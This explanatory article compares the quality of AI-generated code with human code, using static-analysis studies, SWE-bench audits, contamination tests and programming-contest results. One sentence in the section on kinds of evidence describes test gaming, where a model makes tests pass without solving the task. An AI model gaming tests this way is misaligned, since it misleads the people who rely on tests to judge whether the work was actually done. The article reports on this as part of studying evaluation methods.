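# The quality of AI-generated code compared with human code, and the role of human feedback in improving it

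## What code quality means and what AI code is compared with

AI-generated code is source code written by a large language model, usually from a description in ordinary English. A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Since 2021 these models have gone from finishing a programmer's current line to writing whole changes to large software systems, and at some companies they now write most new code. The quality of that code matters because other people have to read, repair, extend and secure it, often for years. Researchers who have compared AI code with human code disagree about the results, and much of the disagreement arises because they defined quality differently and chose different people for the comparison.

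### From autocomplete to agents

In pre-training, developers run the model over huge collections of public source code and ordinary text, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts the next word or symbol well. This works because programmers write the same loops and file-handling routines again and again. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation*, write the result as a probability, P<sub>θ</sub>(y | x), which is the likelihood that a model with parameters θ assigns to a program y given a description x. Generating code means producing a likely y. A likely program may still be bad, because public code contains plenty of bad habits and a model that has only learned to continue text will pick these up along with the good ones. Developers therefore train the model further on feedback, some from people who compare outputs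 (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) and some from running the code to see whether it works.

The code-hosting site GitHub released a preview of its Copilot tool in 2021. Copilot did what Jiang and colleagues define as code completion, predicting the next stretch of code from what the programmer had already typed. The programmer accepted or ignored the suggestion. Chatbots followed, and people copied short pieces of code from them into their editors. Coding agents arrived in 2025. An agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands over many steps until it has finished a task. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. A year later, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months.

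The tasks AI can complete have also grown longer. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks in March 2024 that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person about twelve hours, each with a 50% success rate. The age of a study therefore matters a good deal, since an experiment with the early Copilot measured suggestions a few lines long, while one from 2026 may measure a change to twenty files.

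How much code models now write depends on what one counts. Anthropic gives the most carefully defined first-hand figure. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code. This covers only merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leadership puts the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Redwood Research's earlier *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated a wider gap, with AI writing about 50% of merged code but nearer 90% of all useful code, including one-off scripts. Google (2026) reports that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it.

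Outside the companies that build the models, the numbers are lower. DX (2026), which surveys software teams, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code (code accepted into the codebase) AI had written, and the average was about 30% in the first quarter of 2026. In a survey by the code-analysis company Sonar, respondents put the share of code that AI "generated or significantly assisted" at 42% for 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). On GitHub, more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) began as drafts by AI agents in September, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). None of these figures measures the quality of the code.

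### Correctness, maintainability and security

Correctness means that the code does what someone asked for, including in cases that the request did not spell out. Maintainability is how easily other people can read, change and extend the code later. Anthropic's working definition of good code has just these two parts, that it works and that another engineer can understand it and build on it. Security needs separate treatment because a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could use, may never cause an ordinary user any problems. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue, gives each type of flaw a number, which lets researchers compare results from different tools.

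Most evaluation of AI code has focused on whether the code is correct when it is written. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, object that most of the cost of software comes later, in maintenance. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that make maintenance slower or riskier.

An invented example will make the distinctions concrete. Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a Python function that finds a user by email address, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces. The agent writes this:

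```python
def find_user(conn, email):
    email = email.strip().lower()
    query = "SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return conn.execute(query).fetchone()
```

Here `conn` is an open database connection, and the third line builds a query in SQL, the standard database query language, by joining the address onto a piece of SQL text. The agent also writes three tests, which all pass. They look up `ada@example.com`, the same address with capitals and spaces, and an address that nobody has.

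Now someone types `' OR '1'='1` into the login form. The opening quotation mark ends the quoted text early, and the query becomes:

```sql
SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE email = '' or '1'='1'
```

The last condition is true for every row, so the function returns the first user in the table, who may well be an administrator. This vulnerability is called SQL injection (CWE-89).

There is another fault, which nobody could find by reading the function alone. The codebase already has a helper, `normalise_email`, that trims the spaces and lowers the capitals, and the rest of the program calls it. The agent did not look for the helper and wrote the same steps again. A version without either fault is no longer than the original:

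```python
def find_user(conn, email):
    query = "SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE email = ?"
    return conn.execute(query, (normalise_email(email),)).fetchone()
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database receives the address separately from the query, so nothing in the address can alter what the query does.

### Which instrument catches which fault

Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected answer. They give the clearest result of any quality measure, but the agent's function passes because nobody wrote a test with an apostrophe in the input. Such a test would be useful even without considering attackers, because `o'brien@example.com` is a valid address and the function crashes on it. The apostrophe ends the quoted text, and what remains is not valid SQL. The vulnerability is therefore also a correctness fault, in a case that the request did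 not mention. Tests of the code's current behaviour cannot detect the copied helper, because the copy and the original give the same answer.

Static analysis checks code for suspicious patterns without running it, and each report is called a "finding". Improta and colleagues looked for defects with a different tool for each language (Pylint for Python, PMD for Java, Clang-Tidy for C) and for security weaknesses with the scanner Semgrep. Security scanners look for text joined into a database query, so one would very likely flag the third line. Findings need checking because some are harmless. For example, the scanner might also flag a query in which the joined text is a fixed word that no outsider can change.

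The copied helper is harder for such tools to detect. Clone detectors search for duplicate code, but they normally skip matches this short because every codebase has many of them. Complexity metrics are even less likely to flag it. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, and `find_user` scores 1, the lowest possible value, because it never branches.

An experienced reviewer would probably catch the joined query immediately. She would catch the copied helper only if she knew the codebase, because an outside expert who sees only the changed lines cannot know that `normalise_email` exists. Reviewers also cost money and differ in their standards. Still, researchers can measure the review process. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked review times, comments and requested revisions across 718 firms.

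A tester can check security directly by entering the hostile text and seeing whether the code returns a stranger's record. A successful attack proves that the vulnerability exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the next attacker may be more skilled. This method misses the copied helper because an attacker can't exploit it.

The problem with the helper shows up in later repair work, meaning the fixes, reversals and rewrites that a change needs after merging. Suppose that six months later the company decides to treat `ada+news@example.com` and `ada@example.com` as one customer. A programmer edits `normalise_email`, so the sign-up page now stores the short form, but `find_user` still searches for the long form and finds nobody. Some customers cannot log in, and somebody spends an afternoon working out why. Repair records are the closest measure of maintainability, but they take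 months to build up, and by then it can be hard to tell which change caused the trouble.

Agents sometimes miss existing code, though evidence of how often is limited. The vendor DesignVerse reported that, on legacy systems, agents without special management used firms' own code less than 60% of the time (Constantin, 2026, *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*).

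### Better than which humans?

Improta and colleagues compare AI code with the average open-source function. They collected nearly 800,000 human functions from more than 34,000 GitHub projects and had AI models write their own version of each from its docstring, the short description at the head of the function. Such a collection includes both well-maintained libraries and abandoned weekend projects, so the standard is not demanding, though much of the world's software looks like that. This method also can't reveal one of the two faults in the example, overlooking an existing helper, because a model working from a docstring alone has no surrounding codebase.

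A stricter baseline is the reference patch, the human-written change that solved the task and that a maintainer accepted. A maintainer is a programmer who is responsible for a codebase and decides what to merge. This comparison excludes human attempts that the maintainer rejected. The reference patch may also have improved through rounds of review comments, which the AI's version usually hasn't received.

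Experiments with programmers use another baseline, developers working without AI. Employers want to know how developers who have the tool compare with those who don't. But the AI-assisted code includes the developers' corrections, so the comparison reveals little about what the model would have written unsupervised.

The most demanding baseline is the skilled specialist. Anthropic compares Claude with its own engineers, whom it ranks among the best in the world at building AI systems, and the result depends heavily on which aspect of the code is judged. In one recurring task, Claude must make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. On whether other engineers can build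 on the code, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude worse than their colleagues in late 2025 and roughly level with them by mid-2026, though not everyone there agrees.

Judgments of the agent's `find_user` could vary just as much with the comparison. It is short and comes with tests, so it might well look better than the average open-source function, and it might save a developer half an hour compared with working alone. But a maintainer who knew the codebase would send it back, and no competent security engineer would have written it. Calling it "better than humans" would be true if the comparison were the open-source average and false if it were the specialist.

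### The kinds of evidence

Researchers combine these instruments and baselines in a handful of standard designs, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Kind of evidence | Usual human baseline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis tools run on human and AI versions of the same function | Average open-source function | Findings are not failures, and the function stands alone |
| Benchmarks scored by tests, such as SWE-bench Verified | Reference patch | Code can pass the tests and still be insecure or hard to maintain |
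| Maintainers judging whether code is fit to merge | Accepted change | Few reviewers, from few projects, with differing standards |
| Randomised experiments with programmers | Developer working without AI | Small samples, and tools that change before the results appear |
| Records from real repositories and companies | Other changes in the same projects | People choose which tasks go to the AI, and authorship is often a guess |
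| Security scenarios, attacks and proofs | Often none | Results hold only for the scenarios, attackers or properties that the researchers chose |
| Large programs and long projects written by AI | An estimate of the human effort | Single cases, with no human team doing the same job alongside |

In studies of training, researchers instead change the feedback that a model receives, from people or from running its code, and measure how its output changes. Because they control the feedback, they can tell what caused a difference. However, they often measure the output with the same kind of signal they used in training. A model that learned from tests will do well on tests, but it may do so partly by test gaming, which means making the tests pass without solving the task.

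## Human and AI versions of the same function compared by analysis tools

Fault counts are a poor measure of whether people or models write better code if people write the hard parts of a program and leave the simple ones to a model. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing human and AI versions of the same function. Improta and colleagues did this by having models rewrite human functions from their docstrings, then checking both versions with the same static analysis tools. Both versions in a pair share one description, so neither side has the easier set of tasks.

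Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, built a large collection of such pairs to train a detector for AI-written code. They took functions from about 17,000 GitHub projects and had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, write a version of each. In one pair, the function finds the network port for a program's admin page by searching three environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program). The human version returns the port as text and skips any variable that is missing or empty. GPT-3.5's version returns a number and skips only missing variables. If the first variable is empty, the human version keeps searching, but GPT-3.5's version crashes because it tries to turn empty text into a number. The docstring doesn't mention the return type or empty variables, so two functions with the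 same description can behave differently. A tool that checks each function on its own cannot detect this difference.

### 787,562 pairs in three languages

Improta and colleagues started from these Python and Java pairs and built a similar set for C, giving 285,249 pairs in Python, 221,795 in Java and 280,518 in C. Each human function has three AI counterparts. Two come from DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, which anyone can download. The third comes from an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and the newer gpt-oss-20B for C. Every model except GPT-3.5 also received the function's signature, which is its name and parameters.

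Pylint, PMD and Clang-Tidy have different rules, so their findings for Python and Java code are not directly comparable. Improta and colleagues dropped the rules about style and documentation and sorted the remaining 834 by hand into the categories of Orthogonal Defect Classification, a scheme that groups defects by the kind of change that would remove them. They put Pylint's rule against using a variable before it has a value under "assignment", because the fix is to assign a value, and PMD's rule against too much branching under "algorithm", because the fix is to restructure the logic. One researcher sorted the rules, two others checked the sorting, and the three discussed any disagreements. The security findings did not need sorting because Semgrep attaches a CWE number and a severity rating to each one.

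### Size, branching and defects

| Language | Author | Mean lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Functions with a defect finding | Total defect findings | Empty or invalid code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Human | 12.8 | 4.0 | 55.5% | 429,247 | 1.3% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 38.7% | 185,110 | 0.9% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 5.7 | 2.2 | 61.0% | 319,643 | 7.3% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.2 | 2.7 | 62.5% | 574,916 | 2.5% |
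| Java | Human | 14.1 | 3.7 | 34.3% | 202,129 | 0.1% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 35.3% | 161,056 | 0.9% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 7.6 | 2.1 | 69.9% | 242,437 | 15.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.8 | 2.1 | 27.2% | 123,180 | 1.7% |
| C | Human | 26.4 | 6.0 | 45.9% | 224,585 | 4.1% |
| | gpt-oss-20B | 14.5 | 4.7 | 42.4% | 190,828 | 4.6% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 7.1 | 2.0 | 49.3% | 277,955 | 13.2% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 12.5 | 3.2 | 46.0% | 239,334 | 16.1% |

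The AI functions are about half as long as the human ones, and they branch less. Their lengths also vary less, with a standard deviation about a third of the human one in every language. Improta and colleagues replaced all names and fixed values with placeholders and trained simple statistical models to predict the next symbol. The human Python code took about 0.95 bits per symbol to predict, and the AI code between 0.75 and 0.82, so the AI code is more regular. Even so, the developers whom Xu and colleagues asked to tell human and AI code apart found it hard.

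The Maintainability Index, a widely used score, is higher for the AI code in all three languages. This is weak evidence of quality, because the formula subtracts points for length, branching and the number of symbols. A function can therefore score higher because it is shorter, even if it leaves out part of what it is supposed to do.

Neither human nor AI code consistently has fewer defects. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, has the most findings in Python and the fewest in Java. The types of finding differ more consistently. In human Java code, the most common findings concern tangled control flow, which builds up as people extend a function over the years. Almost half of the human findings in Python (202,259) come from a single rule against using parts of a class whose names begin with an underscore, which marks them as internal. Open-source programmers often use these parts on purpose.

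AI code more often has parameters that the function never uses. In Python, Pylint reported 213,264 unused parameters in Qwen2.5-Coder's code and about 27,000 in the human code. The study's design probably explains part of this difference, because a model that received a signature had to keep every parameter in it, even when the docstring did not explain what the parameter was for. GPT-3.5 chose its own parameters, averaging 1.7 per Python function against 2.3 in the human code, and left about 33,000 unused.

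The same group had published the Python and Java results a year earlier in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025). That paper used the same pairs and reported the same counts, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It concluded that the models were much worse than people at Java, with 22,000 more defective functions on average. But DeepSeek-Coder accounts for all of that gap, with 79,000 more defective functions than the human authors, while GPT-3.5 had 2,000 more and Qwen2.5-Coder had almost 16,000 fewer.

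### Security findings

The security results are more consistent between models. The table gives total Semgrep findings, with those that Semgrep rated "error" or "critical" shown separately for Java and C.

| Author | Python, all | Java, all | Java, high severity | C, all | C, high severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 25,678 | 11,677 | 889 | 58,061 | 13,565 |
| OpenAI model | 40,035 | 29,807 | about 6,500 | 48,222 | 5,941 |
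| DeepSeek-Coder | 39,982 | 76,678 | about 9,700 | 49,907 | 11,491 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 34,250 | 21,301 | 1,409 | 36,973 | 6,580 |

Semgrep reported more findings in all three models' code than in the human code, in both Python and Java. The largest difference in Python is in operating-system command injection (CWE-78), where a program builds a system command from text that an outsider may control. Semgrep reported it 13,419 times in GPT-3.5's code and 2,243 times in the human code. The totals understate the Python gap because about half of the findings in the human code belong to one class, missing checks for unusual conditions (CWE-754), which Semgrep mostly rates as informational. Without that class, GPT-3.5's Python code has about three times as many findings as the human code.

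Writing sensitive information to log files (CWE-532) and leaving debugging code switched on (CWE-489) make up 62% of the findings in DeepSeek-Coder's Java code. The model may have learned the habit from tutorials and quick examples, which often print output.

The pattern reverses in C. Half of the findings in the human code are buffer overflows (CWE-120), in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside, and Semgrep reported fewer of these in every model's code. The AI code has more race conditions (CWE-362), where, for example, an attacker swaps a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it. Even so, the human code has the most high-severity findings, more than twice as many as gpt-oss-20B's.

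### Findings per function and findings per line

All of these totals compare the same number of functions, but the human functions contain about twice as much code. With invented numbers, this is enough to reverse a ranking:

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 100 | 100 |
| Lines of code | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Findings | 60 | 40 |
| Findings per function | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Findings per 100 lines | 2 | 4 |

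The AI code looks better per function and worse per line, and both calculations are correct. Which rate is fairer depends on why the AI code is shorter. If it does the same job in fewer lines, the rate per function is fairer, because there is less code to maintain. If it is shorter because it skips input checks and error handling, the rate per function makes it look better than it is. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models did leave these out, but they could not check by running the code, because most of the functions have no tests.

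Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, which compares 65,663 Python programs by 73 models and includes no human code. They calculate findings per 100 lines by dividing a group's total findings by its total lines. OpenAI's o3 averaged 6.4 Pylint findings per program on easy problems and 9.6 on hard ones. But its hard programs were three times as long, and had 26 findings per 100 lines compared with 52 for the easy ones. Huang and colleagues also separately analysed the programs that passed their tests, since a failed program may be short only because it is unfinished.

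The counts that Improta and colleagues published can be converted in the same way, by dividing the findings per function by the mean number of lines. This gives approximate security findings per 1,000 lines:

| Author | Python | Java | C | C, high severity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7 | 4 | 8 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI model | 21 | 15 | 12 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 25 | 45 | 25 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 17 | 14 | 11 | 1.9 |

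Per line, human code has the fewest findings in every language, including C, where it had the most per function. The human disadvantage in high-severity C findings also mostly disappears, with only gpt-oss-20B still doing better. Human Java code has more defect findings per function than code from GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-Coder, but fewer per line than code from any model.

These rates are rough because the papers report different mean lengths for Qwen2.5-Coder's Python functions, 4.5 lines in the 2025 paper and 7.2 in the 2026 paper. Using the smaller figure would only make the AI code look worse per line.

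### Old models, missing context and cut-off output

The models are old or small. Xu and colleagues collected the GPT-3.5 code in April 2023, so the Python and Java figures for OpenAI describe a model more than three years out of date. To test how much this matters, Improta and colleagues had another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, write 1,000 of the Python functions and 1,000 of the Java ones. It wrote longer functions than GPT-3.5 in both languages, and its Python code had more defect findings but fewer functions with security findings.

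The models in the paired study saw only the docstring, which averaged about 25 words in Python and Java and 39 in C, and none of the surrounding code. The study therefore measures what a model writes in one attempt from a sentence or two. A coding agent in a real repository can read the neighbouring files, so studies of AI code mined from repositories are a useful check on this design.

Improta and colleagues also capped each generated output at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This is well above the length of a typical human function, but it would cut off the longest functions. Code that stops halfway usually cannot be parsed, and the researchers left unparseable code out of the length measurements. The cap would therefore remove some of the longest AI functions while keeping their human counterparts, which would widen the gap in length. Unparseable code also lowers the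 security counts, since Semgrep cannot report on it. In C, 16% of Qwen2.5-Coder's outputs were empty or invalid, which accounts for part of its low total.

Finally, some of the findings are harmless. Clang-Tidy reports any C function with two neighbouring parameters of the same type, because a caller might swap them, but C's own standard library has many functions like this. Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms cancel out because the same rules apply to every author. That is true only if each rule raises false alarms equally often for every author, and Pylint's rule about underscores shows that this may not be the case. Tests that run actual attacks are needed to determine whether anyone could exploit a given security finding.

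### Programming contests as the human baseline

Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) got a different result with a different human baseline. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* compared Python solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4o and by people to introductory, interview and competition-level problems from programming websites. The researchers scanned both sets with SonarQube, a commercial analysis tool. They ran GPT-4o with a plain request, with sample solutions added to the request, and after further training on 240 of the problems and their answers.

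Human solutions accounted for between 83% and 95% of the findings that SonarQube classed as bugs, depending on the difficulty level. Some of this gap comes from the larger amount of human code, because the dataset has several human solutions to each problem, while the further-trained model answered only 480 questions. At introductory level, the odds of a maintainability finding were 3.6 times higher for GPT-4o with a plain request than for people, but at competition level there was no significant difference. SonarQube estimated that the average finding on easy problems would take 3.8 minutes to fix in AI code and 7.2 in human code, compared with 6.1 and 7.0 minutes on competition problems.

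Molison and colleagues also ran a small sample of the code, which Improta and colleagues could not do. All 15 human solutions passed. Of the 15 GPT-4o solutions of each kind, 13 passed when the request included sample solutions, 8 with a plain request and 7 after further training. The further-trained model had the cleanest scans but the lowest pass rate. The 13 passes are not impressive either, because the samples were human solutions to the same problem.

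People write contest solutions to pass the tests, and nobody will maintain the code afterwards, so a quality scanner unsurprisingly reports many issues. The severity ratings also need careful interpretation. SonarQube rated an unused import in one human solution as "critical", although an unused import does not stop a program from working.

### Claude Opus 4.8 on issue-prone tasks

Improta and colleagues used their pairs to build CQBench, a benchmark of 27,346 tasks. They included a task if at least two of the three older models wrote a substantial answer, each of those answers had at least three findings, and the answers shared a type of defect or weakness. In 2026 the group gave 600 of these tasks, 200 per language, to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released that May. The table shows the percentage of functions with at least one finding of each kind.

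| Language | Author | Defect | Security | High-severity security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Human | 62.0% | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.0% | 28.0% | 7.5% |
| Java | Human | 57.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% |
| C | Human | 72.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.5% | 46.5% | 14.0% |

Claude's functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. The earlier AI code may therefore have been so short because the models were older, though Claude also worked without the 512-token cap. Because the lengths are similar, the choice between counting per function and per line matters much less here.

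Claude's functions had about as many defect findings as the human-written ones, 933 against 947 in total. They did worse on security, most clearly in Python, where 15 of Claude's 200 functions had a high-severity finding, compared with 3 of the human ones. Command injection again accounted for much of the difference, with 26 findings against 8. The overall security gap was borderline statistically significant in C and not significant in Java.

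These percentages don't describe ordinary code, because the benchmark over-represents functions that do risky things such as running system commands. In the full collection, 5.6% of human Python functions and 8.9% of human C functions had a security finding, compared with 15.5% and 40% among the 600 tasks. The selection may also be harder on AI than on people, because Improta and colleagues chose tasks where older models had made the same type of mistake, and did not require the human version to have any findings. Descriptions that misled those models could well mislead a newer one, and only a run on randomly chosen functions could show how much of Claude's Python gap comes from this.

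## Benchmarks scored by tests

Improta and colleagues could not run most of the functions they compared, because few of them came with tests. A benchmark avoids this problem by including only tasks that have tests. The model writes code, a program runs the tests, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks on which every test passes.

OpenAI's HumanEval (2021) has 164 short Python problems. Each one gives the model a function's name, its parameters and a docstring, and the model writes the rest. Codex, the OpenAI model family behind the first Copilot, solved about 29% of the problems on its first attempt. By 2024 the leading models were solving more than 90%, so HumanEval could no longer distinguish between them.

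### From single functions to real issues

Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), its tasks come from issues (bug reports and requests) that people had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The agent's changes must pass all of them. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The others already pass, and check that the agent has not broken anything else.

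One task concerns Django, a framework for building websites, which accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. Django checked usernames against a pattern, and the human fix changed the end of it:

```python
r'^[\w.@+-]+$'     # before
r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'    # after
```

In Python, `$` matches at the end of the text or just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the very end. A test for this fix can try a username ending in a line break, which the old pattern accepts and the new one rejects. Other tests can check that ordinary usernames still work.

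In 2024 OpenAI had experienced programmers check 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of coding agents. The research organisation Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* that it runs agents without internet access and deletes each project's later history because it contains the human fix.

The reference patch always passes because the tests come from the same pull request. Another engineer working only from the issue might fail some of the tests, so a typical engineer's score could be below 100%. The leaderboard has no human entries to show how often this would happen.

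### Strict tests and weak tests

Tests can fail valid code by checking details that the task never mentioned, or pass faulty code by leaving part of the task unchecked. The tests for `find_user` did not check for SQL injection, so a function with that vulnerability passed them.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked features missing from the description. For example, one task was to make Pylint's diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

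OpenAI audited only tasks that its model o3 tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still more than the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. The audit also provides little evidence about weak tests, because these let incorrect code pass, and OpenAI did not examine the tasks that o3 reliably passed.

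OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. By July 2026 it had audited this benchmark as well, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrawn the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. Weak tests were the fault the engineers chose most often in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

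Scale AI then repaired its benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe faults of both kinds:

- **Strict:** A task asked for a scan of the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the agent was to use the name of its folder. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. Once the instructions mentioned removing the ending, all five systems in the comparison solved a task that none had solved before.
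- **Weak:** A task asked for a cache, which stores results so that a program need not compute them again. The tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 228 of the repairs changed only the grading files or added a fact about the environment. Engineers checked the rewritten instructions by solving the tasks from the text alone.

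Better tests still cannot settle everything about a change, since maintainers reject some code that passes every test.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. SWE-bench is vulnerable to it because its tasks come from public projects, and developers train models on public code. To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, with up to 15 turns for each. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the Django username fix, including the line numbers, from only the task's ID.

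Contamination can also let a model pass tests that demand more than the task description. The tests for another Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from around Django 4.1 and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

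It is harder to tell how much contamination raises scores. *SWE-rebench* (2025) compared results on newly collected tasks with results on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that some models' scores might be inflated. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, reported that GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 14.9% of a private set, but the private tasks may be harder.

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for contamination by checking whether the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified did better on older tasks, which have been public for longer. Task age had no detectable effect (the correlation was −0.07). This is weak evidence against contamination, because even the newest tasks were public before developers trained the leading models.

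Agents can also find answers during the test if they have internet access, so Dan and colleagues blocked every connection except the one to the model.

### Scores in late 2026

The table gives the best published result that each benchmark's authors or auditors report, with the date, since newer models may have done better.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 issues in Python projects | 80.9% | February 2026 |
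| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 repaired tasks | 99.4% (Claude Opus 5) | October 2026 |
| DeepSWE | 113 newly written tasks | 70% (GPT-5.5) | Mid-2026 |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 tasks chosen to be hard | 67.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | November 2026 |
| Real-SWE | 10 tasks from private code | 38.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) | September 2026 |

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro no longer separate the best systems. The top score on Verified rose by only six points in the six months before OpenAI's audit. Liu and colleagues analysed Verified's public leaderboard, whose entries date from 2023 to 2025, and found that the top ten systems all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only 164 tasks separated them. Among the top thirty, no system was significantly better than the one directly below it.

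The leading systems' results follow human estimates of difficulty. Before any of these systems existed, programmers estimated how long each task would take a person. They expected 49% of the 285 tasks that all ten systems solved to take under 15 minutes, and none to take more than four hours. They expected 33% of the 51 tasks that none of the systems solved to take over an hour.

The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on which of nine scaffolds it used. Later models may depend less on the scaffold. When Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds each, the scores of two of the models varied by less than two points.

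Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid the faults of older ones. According to Epoch AI, the DeepSWE tasks are original, nobody has added their solutions to the public projects, and the graders check what the code does rather than how the agent wrote it. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) uses change requests written by practising engineers. The median request is 148 words long, and the median human solution changes 471 lines. The graders give partial credit, so 67.3% is an average mark. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full marks in all five attempts. Pigott selected tasks that were difficult for current models, so the average would probably be higher on everyday engineering work.

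### Programming contests

Programming contests provide the most direct comparison with people, because models and contestants attempt the same new problems under the same time limit. Each problem asks for a short program that must pass hidden tests within limits on running time and memory. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) generated huge numbers of programs for each problem, filtered them, and submitted a few that behaved differently from one another. It ranked near the median participant on the contest site Codeforces.

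Models overtook the best contestants within four years. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, OpenAI's system was in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025, when only five of the 330 contestants beat it. In the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems, OpenAI's models solved all 12, which would have won. Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved 10, including one that, according to Google DeepMind (2025), no student team solved.

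In July 2026 an OpenAI system competed in an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, whose finalists are among the world's strongest competitive programmers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Two of the problems were not solved by any human. OpenAI sponsored the event.

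At the IOI a month later, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia scored 535.4 out of 600. The best contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues ran the system during the contest, with the same time limit and limit of 50 submissions per problem (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). The run was unofficial, the organisers did not supervise it, and it used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 processors.

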